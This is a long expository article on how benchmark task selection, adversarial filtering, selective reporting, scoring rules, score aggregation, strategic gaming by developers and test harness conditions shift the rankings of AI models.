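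Choosing among questions of the same kind usually has less effect on rankings. *Benchmark^2* (2026) describes selecting 35% of the questions for quality, which left the order of models nearly unchanged (an average Kendall correlation of 0.93). Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, compared SWE-bench Verified with the larger pool its tasks came from. Two of 276 pairs of systems changed order, no more than random selections of the same size would produce. A designer who wants to change the winner is therefore probably more likely to succeed by changing the kind of task than by reducing the number of questions.

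### Covering only some languages or subjects

SWE-bench shows how a benchmark's tasks can be narrow without any intent to favour particular systems. Its 2,294 original tasks came from just 12 projects, written mainly in Python, according to *SWE-smith* (2025). Python projects are convenient for benchmark builders because, as *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, setting one up usually takes one simple command, whereas other languages need much more varied preparation.

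Developers then built coding agents for SWE-bench, often relying on tools that work only with Python. *SWE-smith* describes this as, in effect, overfitting to the benchmark. The agent Agentless supports only Python, so *RepoLaunch* had to leave it out of its multi-language tests. When *SWE-smith* introduced a version of SWE-bench with 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, the best existing methods did markedly worse.

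A Python-only test raises nearly every model's score. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where models write tests that reproduce software faults, all 12 combinations of model and method did better in Python than across all languages. Higher scores in Python bias the ranking only if some models gain more than others.

Which model comes first seems to depend on the programming language of the tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) tested nine models with the same harness in eight languages, and six of them led in at least one. OpenAI's o1 came first in Python with 48.2%, DeepSeek-R1 in Java with 22.7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Go with 5.8%. GPT-4o came seventh in Python but first in C++, with 7.0%. Success rates outside Python and Java were so low that a few tasks could decide the lead, so the C++ result is weak evidence that GPT-4o was the best model for C++. The Java result is more reliable, but o1 was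 less than two points behind.

Python still dominates coding benchmarks. When Diddee and colleagues searched their collection for items about writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A model unusually good at Go would get little credit on a typical coding benchmark.

The choice of human languages raises the same problem. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares models' ranking across European languages with their ranking on standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.40 with GPQA Diamond and zero with BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The comparison covers only five models, so the result is only suggestive.

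### Keeping only the questions a model failed

Designers want hard benchmarks because every model soon scores near 100% on an easy one. A common way to make a benchmark hard is to run an existing model on the candidate questions and throw out those it solves. This biases the benchmark against the model used as the filter.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 50 of 100 questions, and the designers keep only the 50 that A failed. B's new score depends on how many of those it also failed.

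| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | A's new score | B's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% | 50% |
| Mostly shared mistakes | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0% | 20% |

If a benchmark keeps only the questions that model A failed, A scores zero. The filter removes every question that A solved and model B failed, but keeps those that B solved and A failed. B's advantage shrinks as the two models share more mistakes, and disappears only if B fails every question that A failed. A designer could exploit this by filtering against a competitor's model and not their own.

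Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. They say this penalised those five and gave any new model an artificial advantage. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, adds that such filtering exaggerates progress. Suppose a model solves 70% of the candidate questions and the designers keep the 30% it failed. If an equally good new model's mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would be expected to score 70% on these, and the public would see a rise from zero to 70%. shash42 accepts that real models' mistakes are related, so the true effect is smaller.

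Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how rankings change depending on which model filters out the easy questions. They filtered four sets of questions with each of 18 language models in turn, then ranked all 18 on what was left. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was built from the same underlying model, and none rose. Filtering with strong models also made the rankings noisier in general. On one set, where most models had scored 80–90%, none got above 45% after the strongest filter, barely better than guessing. The remaining questions were also the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most, so some may have been ambiguous or mislabelled.

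Newer benchmarks often filter questions with a panel of models instead of one. Suppose a panel has four members, including model A, and the designers keep a question if fewer than half of them solve it. A's result affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three has solved the question. In that case, the designers keep the question if A fails it and drop it if A solves it, so counting A's result can only lower A's score or leave it unchanged.

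Li proved this for panels in general, as long as the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored, and used stored results to measure the penalty. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, being on an eight-model panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points, while being on a 96-model panel lowered it by 0.39. On MMLU the penalty was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64. Some of the penalty remained when Li scored the models on their answers to differently worded prompts, which had not been used in the filtering. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family also scored about 0.66 points lower than they did with a more mixed panel.

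Four points can easily decide a close ranking, but Li's panels were random, unlike real ones. The closest the study comes to a real case is MMLU-Pro, whose makers removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Four of the eight belonged to the Llama 2 family. Li had results for five of the eight, which scored 1.68 points lower on the remaining questions than models outside the panel with similar accuracy. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained about one. When Li added models derived from the filter models, 36 pairs of systems clearly changed order, and in every pair the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. A later review also removed questions from MMLU-Pro, so the panel may not explain all of these differences. Among systems that scored clearly above chance and had no link to Llama 2's descendants, the order changed no more than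 it would have with random questions.

Filtering can also put the benchmark owner's models at a disadvantage. When OpenAI built FrontierScience, a set of research and olympiad questions, it discarded some tasks that its internal models had solved. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) say they expect this to bias the benchmark against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad questions, with 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%. If GPT-5.2 was closely related to the models used for filtering, its real lead was probably larger.

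### Reporting a subset

A developer who has no say in a benchmark's design can still choose which parts of it to advertise. On SuperGLUE, six models could each have truthfully claimed first place on some set of four tasks. Wohnig and colleagues list such selective reporting among the ways developers create an illusion of all-round ability.

Subset reporting is hard to detect because a missing score has many possible explanations. *Language Equality has a Price* takes its scores from the developers' own release pages and has gaps wherever a developer gave no result. Some developers may have hidden a bad score, but others may never have run the test.

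*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) simulates how missing scores affect a ranking. The researchers took a table of known scores for 30 models, deleted three quarters of the entries in the part used for ranking, and ranked the models from what was left. After random deletion, models moved an average of 3.7 places from their positions in the full ranking. When high scores were much more likely to be kept, or when low scores were, the average shift was between 5.0 and 6.6 places. Missing scores therefore distort a ranking more when their absence depends on the result, but nobody knows how strongly real omissions depend on it.

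A single test can also mislead when it is used to represent a whole subject. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often report only one bias benchmark, the accuracy score from BBQ. BBQ rankings resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but a model that reasons badly may too. A developer with a strong reasoning model can therefore score well on BBQ without doing much to reduce bias.

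### Changing the tasks after seeing the results

Once results are known, anyone who adds or drops a task can see which systems the change will help, but there are often good reasons to make it anyway. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found ambiguous questions, grading mistakes and wrong reference solutions in all of them. They excluded flawed questions after the models had answered. In many cases the model had been right and the reference solution wrong, so keeping the questions would have been unfair.

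Correcting errors in a benchmark's answers can introduce a bias if the experts checking them look harder at one model's failures. An audit limited to the questions that model X got wrong would find every error that had lowered X's score. It would miss any question where the official answer was wrong, X gave the same answer, and a rival model was marked wrong for giving the correct one. A fair audit has to choose questions regardless of which models failed them.

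Changing a benchmark's tasks also breaks comparisons over time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that somebody has to rerun the older models after an update. Otherwise, a new model's score on the new tasks will appear beside an old model's score on the old ones. Switching to another benchmark creates the same problem. OpenAI made such a switch in February 2026, from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, which jmersh describes in *When Coding Benchmarks Stop Measuring Progress*.

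### When a narrow selection is fair

Dehghani and colleagues observe that every benchmark reflects a view of what is important. No selection of tasks is neutral, so narrowness alone can't be a fault. A company that writes only Python has more use for a Python ranking than for an average over eight languages. shash42 regards a narrow choice of tasks as a practical compromise that designers can fix by giving the benchmark a more accurate name. *RepoLaunch* does this with SWE-bench-Live/Windows, a set of 600 faults specific to Windows. Because the name makes the scope clear, the benchmark is not unfair to a model that would have done better on Linux.

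The defence fails when people claim more than the tasks support. The original SWE-bench is a reasonable test of repairing faults in Python projects, but a biased test of software engineering in general. Benchmark designers can rely on the defence only if they disclose enough for readers to judge which claims the tasks support. They need to state the benchmark's purpose, including what it leaves out, as Desai and colleagues recommend. They should also say where the candidate tasks came from and what rule they used to select them. If models filtered the tasks, Li wants the designers to name those models and their families, give the exact rule, and publish the result for each question.

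The timing of the choice matters too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests a way of helping models apply legal rules, openly acknowledges that its three original tasks were chosen because they suited the method. The researchers then drew six more tasks at random and fixed the choice before reading the task descriptions. Most of the six were of a different kind, so they were a much better test of whether the method works generally.

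Designers can also check whether their choices affected the ranking. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasting in simulated worlds, deliberately included more of some kinds of question than others. It then reweighted the scores to correct for this and found the order of 24 models nearly unchanged. It acknowledges that reweighting cannot undo the earlier decision to split the questions into separate sets.

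Few benchmarks disclose this much. Li audited ten widely used ones, mostly for search, recommendation and filling gaps in databases of facts. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the material they could have used, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. Li was able to restore the missing material for one of them, which reversed one of 15 comparisons between models. That reversal depended on the measure of accuracy, so an undisclosed restriction doesn't always make a ranking wrong, but nobody can check without the missing material.

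Disclosing that a model was used to filter tasks does not remove the bias against it, so Li recommends reporting results for such models, and for models related to them, separately from the rest.

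## How answers are scored and scores combined

Two benchmarks with the same tasks can rank the same systems differently, because their designers decide how much credit each answer gets and how to combine the scores into a ranking.

### Pass, fail and partial credit

Pass/fail scoring gives an answer full marks or none. This makes sense when a nearly right answer is useless, as with a repair that leaves the fault in place. But it ignores partial success. Suppose ten tasks ask for a faster program, and the pass mark is the speed-up that a human expert achieved. System X matches the expert on five tasks and achieves no speed-up on the other five. System Y reaches nine tenths of the expert's speed-up on all ten. X scores 50% and Y scores zero. If the designers give credit in proportion to the speed-up, X still scores 50% but Y scores 90%.

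Both scores are defensible. A company that wants faster programs should prefer Y, while a researcher who wants to know whether AI can equal human experts learns more from X's five successes. But a designer who already knows that Y is consistent and X is erratic can pick the scoring rule that makes a particular system win.

Benchmark designers must also choose a scale for partial credit. Suppose the expert made a program ten times faster and a system made it nine times faster. The system scores 0.9 if credit is based on speed-up, but about 0.99 if it is based on time saved, because the expert cut the running time by 90% and the system cut it by 89%.

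### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier, the test or program that decides whether an answer is correct, can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Earlier examples include repairs that passed SWE-bench's tests but maintainers would not have merged, and correct programs that failed because they exceeded a time limit.

Suppose a system really solves a share p of the tasks. If the verifier rejects a share f of its right answers and accepts a share g of its wrong ones, then:

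measured score = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose model A solves 60% of the tasks and model B solves 50%. If the verifier rejects 10% of each model's right answers and accepts 5% of its wrong ones, A scores 56% and B scores 47.5%. The gap shrinks slightly, but A still ranks first. Errors that affect every system equally therefore do limited harm, as long as they are not very common. The order can change when the verifier rejects more of one system's right answers. If it rejects 25% of A's, perhaps because A lays them out unusually, A's score drops to 47% and B ranks first.

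A hidden format requirement can reward contamination, the presence of benchmark material in a model's training data. Suppose a task is to write a function that reports the average of a list, but the test accepts only the text "Average: 4.50". A model whose function returns 4.5 has solved the task as written but fails the test. Another model can pass by luck, or because the original program was in its training data and it reproduces the wording.

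Openly stating a format requirement is fairer, but the requirement still affects what the score measures. HELM Long Context, one of the HELM leaderboards run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tests models on very long inputs. In one of its tasks, OpenAI-MRCR, a model reads a long conversation containing several near-identical requests, such as requests for poems about tapirs, and must then reproduce one particular poem with a random string of characters in front. The prompt states this clearly. A response without the string scores zero, and any other response is scored on its similarity to the correct text. A model that finds the right poem but omits the string therefore scores lower than one that adds the string to the wrong poem, if the two poems share some wording. The task measures how well a model follows an instruction as well as how well it recalls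 a long text.

Because of Goodhart's law, wrongly accepted answers are probably the greater danger once developers compete on a score.

### Two benchmarks for faster code

GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether an AI agent can make real software run faster without breaking it. GSO has 102 tasks and SWE-fficiency has 498, each with a reference patch, an existing change that speeds up the same code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared eight systems that appear on both leaderboards. All eight use the same agent software, OpenHands, with different models, so differences in agent software probably explain little.

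GSO uses pass/fail scoring. A system passes a task if its patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference, and its score is the percentage of tasks it passes. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. For each task i, it divides the system's speed-up by the reference's to get a ratio r, and then takes a harmonic mean over the N tasks:

score = N / Σ 1/max(rᵢ, 0.001)

The 0.001 is a floor, which stops a single task from adding more than 1,000 to the sum. A system that matches the reference on 497 of the 498 tasks and scores 0.001 on the other still gets only about 0.33 overall, compared with 1 for a system that matches every reference. The 497 tasks add 1 each to the sum and the failure adds 1,000, so the overall score is 498/1497.

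The other 497 programs cannot make up for the failure, however fast they become, because the sum stays above 1,000 and the score stays below 0.498. A system that reaches only half the reference's speed-up on every task scores 0.5 and ranks higher.

The real leaderboard shows a similar pattern. For each of the eight systems, its ten worst tasks (2% of the benchmark) made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. Claude Opus 4.5 came first even though a single task accounted for a third of its sum.

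To see how much the penalty mattered, Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2.

| Model | Rank on GSO | Official rank on SWE-fficiency | Rank on SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
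| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the higher floor, six of the eight systems changed rank on SWE-fficiency, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost first place to Claude Opus 4.6. The new order better matches the number of tasks on which each model beat the reference, which was 258 for Opus 4.6, 259 for GPT-5.2 and 212 for Opus 4.5. It is also much closer to GSO's official ranking, differing on three of the 28 pairs of systems, while the official SWE-fficiency ranking differs on nine.

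Chen and colleagues also applied each benchmark's scoring rule to the other's results. The disagreements fell from nine to six when both benchmarks used GSO's pass mark, but rose to eleven when both used SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean. The leaderboards therefore differ partly because of their scoring rules and partly because of their tasks.

They do not recommend 0.5 as the correct floor, and they accept that a benchmark may reasonably punish severe slowdowns, since someone who runs a large service may care most about the worst case. But SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as if the system had changed nothing, so the penalty for failing grows with the speedup of the reference patch. If the reference patch made the program twice as fast, a failure adds 2 to the sum, and if it made the program 500 times faster, a failure adds 500. The tasks with the largest reference speedups therefore dominate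 the score, which is hard to justify as a measure of reliability.

The reference patches are not fully dependable either. Chen and colleagues reran them three times on each of four types of cloud machine. In all twelve runs, 39 of GSO's 102 reference patches and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 met their own benchmark's validity rule. On a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 did, mainly because its typical reference patch hardly changed the running time. Passing all twelve runs is a strict standard, and most of GSO's reference patches were still faster than the original code in every run. But a pass mark set at the reference's speed is less meaningful if the reference's speed-up depends on the machine.

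### Four ways to combine scores

Let s(A, t) be the score of system A on task t, with m tasks and n systems.

| Rule | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/m) × Σ s(A, t), summed over all tasks |
| Median | The middle one of A's m scores in order of size |
| Mean win rate | (1/m) × Σ [number of rivals B with s(A, t) ≥ s(B, t)] / (n − 1), summed over all tasks |
| Pairwise majority | A ranks at least level with B if s(A, t) ≥ s(B, t) on at least m/2 tasks |

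The mean depends on the size of the gaps between systems, so tasks on which scores vary widely influence the ranking more than tasks on which all systems score about the same. Mean win rate and pairwise majority use only the order of the systems on each task. In the earlier five-task example, pairwise majority, like the count of wins, would have put C first, because C beat both rivals on three of the five tasks.

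Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. Each model loses to another, so none is the winner.

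Even a plain mean involves a choice of weights, because it counts every benchmark equally. *BenchScope* (2026) tests how much this choice matters on a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Two of the six, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, so whatever they measure counts twice. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader down to fourth place, though nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Across 10,000 sets of random weights, the leader changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of those weightings were too extreme for anyone to propose seriously. When the random weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in only 12% of cases. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking as a whole more than the choice of weights did.

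### Bribing the voters

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a leaderboard as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task's ballot ranks the models by their scores on that task. A developer who trains a model on a task's test questions is like someone who bribes a voter to move one candidate up the ballot and leave the others in the same order. Voting theorists call this shift bribery and have studied how hard it is to find the cheapest set of voters to bribe.

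Under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least training effort is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This offers very little protection against gaming, because the result concerns the worst case, and real benchmarks are small enough for ordinary software to solve exactly. Gordienko and colleagues did so for thousands of models on a laptop in about two hours. A developer also doesn't need the best plan. If every task takes the same effort to train on, a fast method can find a plan that needs at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. If the minimum is ten, the plan has no more than 16. A developer can also avoid the calculation entirely by training on every task.

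Under the mean, the problem is easy. Let Δ be the gap between the leader's mean and the target model's, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the most that the target could gain on each task, from the largest down. The number of tasks the developer needs is the smallest k for which:

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ

Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 60, 50 and 40 on five tasks, for a mean of 64, and the leader scores 80 on every task. To match the leader's mean, the model needs 5 × 16 = 80 more points in total. Training on its worst task could add at most 60 points, but training on its two worst could add up to 110, for a mean of 86. The median is even easier to manipulate here. The model already scores at least 80 on two tasks, so raising a third score to 80 lifts its median from 60 to 80, level with the leader's.

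Gordienko and colleagues applied all four rules to two sets of real results. One covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, as tested by HELM. The other covered 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, taken from a public leaderboard for open models. For each model, they calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train on for it to come first. The table gives the median over all models.

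| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate in both. When scores are averaged, raising one score from 40 to 100 adds 60 points to the total, which can offset small deficits on many other tasks. Under mean win rate, the same improvement counts only for the rivals that the model newly matches or beats on that task. If it already matched or beat 80% of them, a perfect score adds only 20 percentage points to its win rate there.

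The typical model in these figures is far from the top, so its developer would have little hope of passing it off as the leader. Developers of the best quarter of the models could more realistically cheat their way to first place. On MMLU, they would need to cheat on a median of 6.5 subjects under the mean and 21 under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the medians are nine tasks under the mean and 18 under mean win rate. Mean win rate is still the hardest to game, but 21 of MMLU's 57 subjects is not very many for a determined developer.

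The calculation favours the manipulator by assuming that training on a task always raises its score to 100%, never lowers a score elsewhere, and provokes no response from rivals. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked questions may help only partly and may harm performance on other tasks. The calculation also assumes that training on one task doesn't improve scores on others, which works against the manipulator. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors, practice on similar questions raised scores, so training on one mathematics subject might well help with the rest. The percentages are therefore better suited to comparing rules than to estimating how hard cheating would be.

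### The cost of win rate

A model's win rate depends on which rivals are present, so adding or removing one can reorder the others. Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, A and B, and A leads by three wins to two over five tasks. A third model, C, then joins and finishes directly behind B on every task. The order is A, B, C on the three tasks that A wins and B, C, A on the other two. If a model gets one win for each rival it beats on each task, B now leads A by seven wins to six.

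| | Wins before C joins | Wins after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | – | 2 |

Adding C moves B into first place, although A and B have not changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. This happens because B beats C on all five tasks, while A beats C on only three. C could be a slightly weaker version of B from the same developer, so mean win rate may let a developer climb the ranking by entering a second model, even though it makes climbing by training on test questions difficult.

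Zhang and Hardt explain why no rule of this type can avoid such problems entirely. They adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections in the early 1950s. Consider any rule that uses only the order of the models on each task, with at least three tasks and three models, and that has to produce a ranking whatever those orders are. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If every task places one model above another, the final ranking does too.
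- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Mean win rate meets the first two conditions, so it must break the last. Pairwise majority compares each pair independently of the others, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to the mean because the mean uses the scores themselves, but the result then depends on the scale of each score.

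Zhang and Hardt measured the problem on eleven real leaderboards that rank by win rate, including several from HELM. They kept the top 20% of the models and searched the remaining 80% for the additions that would most change the order at the top. On more than half of the leaderboards, they could move at least one top model by half the length of the list or more. These are nearly the worst cases they could find, and ordinary new entries would change the order less. But a developer who wanted to rearrange the top could run the same search.

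To test seven benchmarks that rank models by their mean score, they also replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found a change that reversed the order of 13% of all pairs of models, even when every task had to keep at least half of its correct answers.

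Across both groups, rankings were easier to disturb when a benchmark's tasks gave less consistent comparisons of the models. The correlation was 0.96 for the benchmarks that use the mean and 0.61 for those that use win rates. A hundred copies of one task would give a perfectly stable ranking, because no reweighting could change it, but they would measure only one thing, so stability alone is poor evidence that a ranking is good. A benchmark with varied tasks measures more, but its ranking depends more on how the designers combine the scores.

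According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's makers originally chose mean win rate because its tests used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales is problematic. In 2025 they used the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because a win rate depends on which models are compared and is very sensitive to small differences in score. The Arabic and long-context leaderboards from later that year also report means.

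HELM Long Context averages each model's scores across five tasks, and its published results for eleven models can illustrate both averages and win rates. The win rates below come from the same scores as the averages.

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.72 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.74 |

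GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and win rate, but GPT-4.1 mini is second by the mean and fifth by win rate, while Llama 4 Maverick is fifth by the mean and second by win rate. Both of HELM's objections to win rates apply here. On OpenAI-MRCR, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214, on a sample of only 100 questions, and a win rate counts each of these trivial differences as a full win. A model's win rate also depends on which other models are included. If Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is seventh by the mean, is removed, Maverick no longer leads Gemini 2.0 Flash but ties with it.

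The original objection to the mean also applies here. Scores for summarising novels run only from 0.110 to 0.176, because the metric counts overlapping word sequences and gives every model a low score. Scores for one of the question-answering tasks run from 0.35 to 0.70. Llama 4 Scout is the best summariser of the eleven models, but its lead over the worst adds only 0.013 to its overall mean, and it finishes eighth. Summarising's small influence on the ranking is an unintended result of the choice of metric.

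HELM's change of rule seems reasonable for a leaderboard that constantly adds models, since a published ranking should not shift with each addition. But it makes the ranking somewhat less resistant to developers who train on a few tasks, and Gordienko and colleagues think designers should treat that resistance as a central criterion. Designers could also put every task on a common scale before averaging, but if they base the scale on the spread of current models' scores, the ranking again depends on which models are included.

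### Weights that developers respond to

All of these rules treat the scores as given. But developers look at the weights before deciding what to work on, so a designer who gives coding half the total will get more effort on coding. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) ask which weights a designer should choose given this response. They use a model from economics in which a principal (here the benchmark's designer) sets a reward and an agent (an AI lab) responds to it.

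The version with one test item shows how it works. The designer announces a weight v for the item. The lab then chooses an amount of effort, a, and each unit of effort raises the expected score by one point. Effort costs a²/(2x), so a large x means that improvement is cheap. The score also varies by chance, with variance s, and the lab dislikes risk to a degree r. The lab therefore chooses a to maximise:

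va − a²/(2x) − (r/2)v²s

The best choice is a = vx, so a higher weight or cheaper improvement brings more effort. If each point is worth w to society, the designer wants the weight that maximises this benefit minus the cost of the lab's effort and the burden of its risk:

wvx − v²x/2 − (r/2)v²s

The answer is:

v = wx / (x + rs)

With no noise, the weight should equal the item's value to society. Noise lowers it, because the lab bears the risk of a poor score through bad luck. Suppose w and r are both 1. An item with x = 4 and variance s = 1 gets a weight of 0.8. The weight falls to 0.5 if improvement is harder, with x = 1, or if x stays at 4 but the variance rises to 4. An item that no amount of effort can improve should get no weight, however valuable improvement would be, because weighting it would expose the lab to risk without producing any progress.

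With many items, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where v is the list of weights and w is the list of values. M records how easily effort improves each item and which items improve together, and Σ records the noise. Equal weights are best only in special cases.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, cost and noise for a collection of common question sets that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. They based value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. Every mathematics question scored lower on this measure than at least one general-knowledge question. They estimated cost by comparing versions of a small model with different amounts of training. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the questions, at a median cost of about $8,500. More general pretraining was cheapest for only 14%, at a median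 of about $250,000. Equal weights would therefore tend to draw labs towards fine-tuning. They estimated noise by comparing copies of another small model that differed only in their random starting conditions, and found that HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU after allowing for difficulty.

These estimates are far from a usable set of weights, and Haupt and colleagues do not calculate one. The estimates cover the wishes of workers but not those of consumers, scientists or anyone else with an interest in AI. The models have 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, whose costs and noise could be quite different. The basic theory also assumes only one lab, although an extension to two competing labs gives a formula of the same form.

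A more serious problem for a benchmark that people try to game is that the model counts every extra point on an item as a real benefit worth w. If developers can easily raise an item's score by memorising its answers, x is large and the formula gives that item more weight, when a designer worried about gaming would want to give it less. The designer could correct for this by lowering w for items that are easy to memorise, but would first need to know how much of a typical gain on each item is real.

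## Test conditions and unequal comparisons

A language model only produces text, so to repair a program it needs a harness that shows it the files and runs its commands. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). A change of harness can thus shift a score by more than the two to four points that research papers often present as real advances in models.

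### What can differ between two runs

People run even multiple-choice tests in different ways. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions with four answer choices each. In its newsletter, Epoch AI compared four common programs for running it. Only two of the four tell the model to think step by step. Their default temperatures, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words, are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. OpenAI's simple-evals also gives some models extra instructions, including a long set for two Claude models.

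When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about three points.

The company that runs the model can matter more. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same downloadable models through different providers. Some providers rejected requests because of traffic limits, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they had advertised. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer, so models lost points because of their providers' faults. (For its public results, it normally clears the errors first.) The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the industry's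 standard one.

Tools can change the order of models as well as their scores. BenchCAD asks a model to write code that reproduces a machine part from pictures. The score is the overlap between the two shapes, from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes these results:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 |
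| Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |

Fable 5 is slightly ahead of Opus 5 without tools, but Opus 5 is far ahead when the models can use tools to draw their parts and check them.

The form of the input also affects scores. OfficeQA Pro consists of questions about old US Treasury documents. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the pages as images, and it scored 57.9%. Anthropic measured 67.1% using extracted text, but it tested Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

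More reasoning effort usually, but not always, raises a score. FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, fails any repair that changes files outside the task. Fable 5.1 scores highest at medium effort, because at higher levels it adds small changes that nobody requested. OpenAI reports the highest score from any effort level, according to the notes to its *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a reasonable way to find a model's best setting, but the highest score may be partly luck. If a model were equally good at five effort levels, and each score had an independent standard error of two points, the highest of the five would on average be about 2.3 points too high.

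Limits on time, tokens or turns (exchanges between the model and its tools) can halve a score. On a test of writing attacks on browser software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's 300-turn limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. In a footnote, OpenAI calls the lower figure an artefact, but it still prints that figure in the table beside Astra's 39.0%.

The number of attempts needs care because there are several ways to count them. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and data tasks, Anthropic gave each model three attempts:

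| Model | Average success rate | At least one success | Three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |

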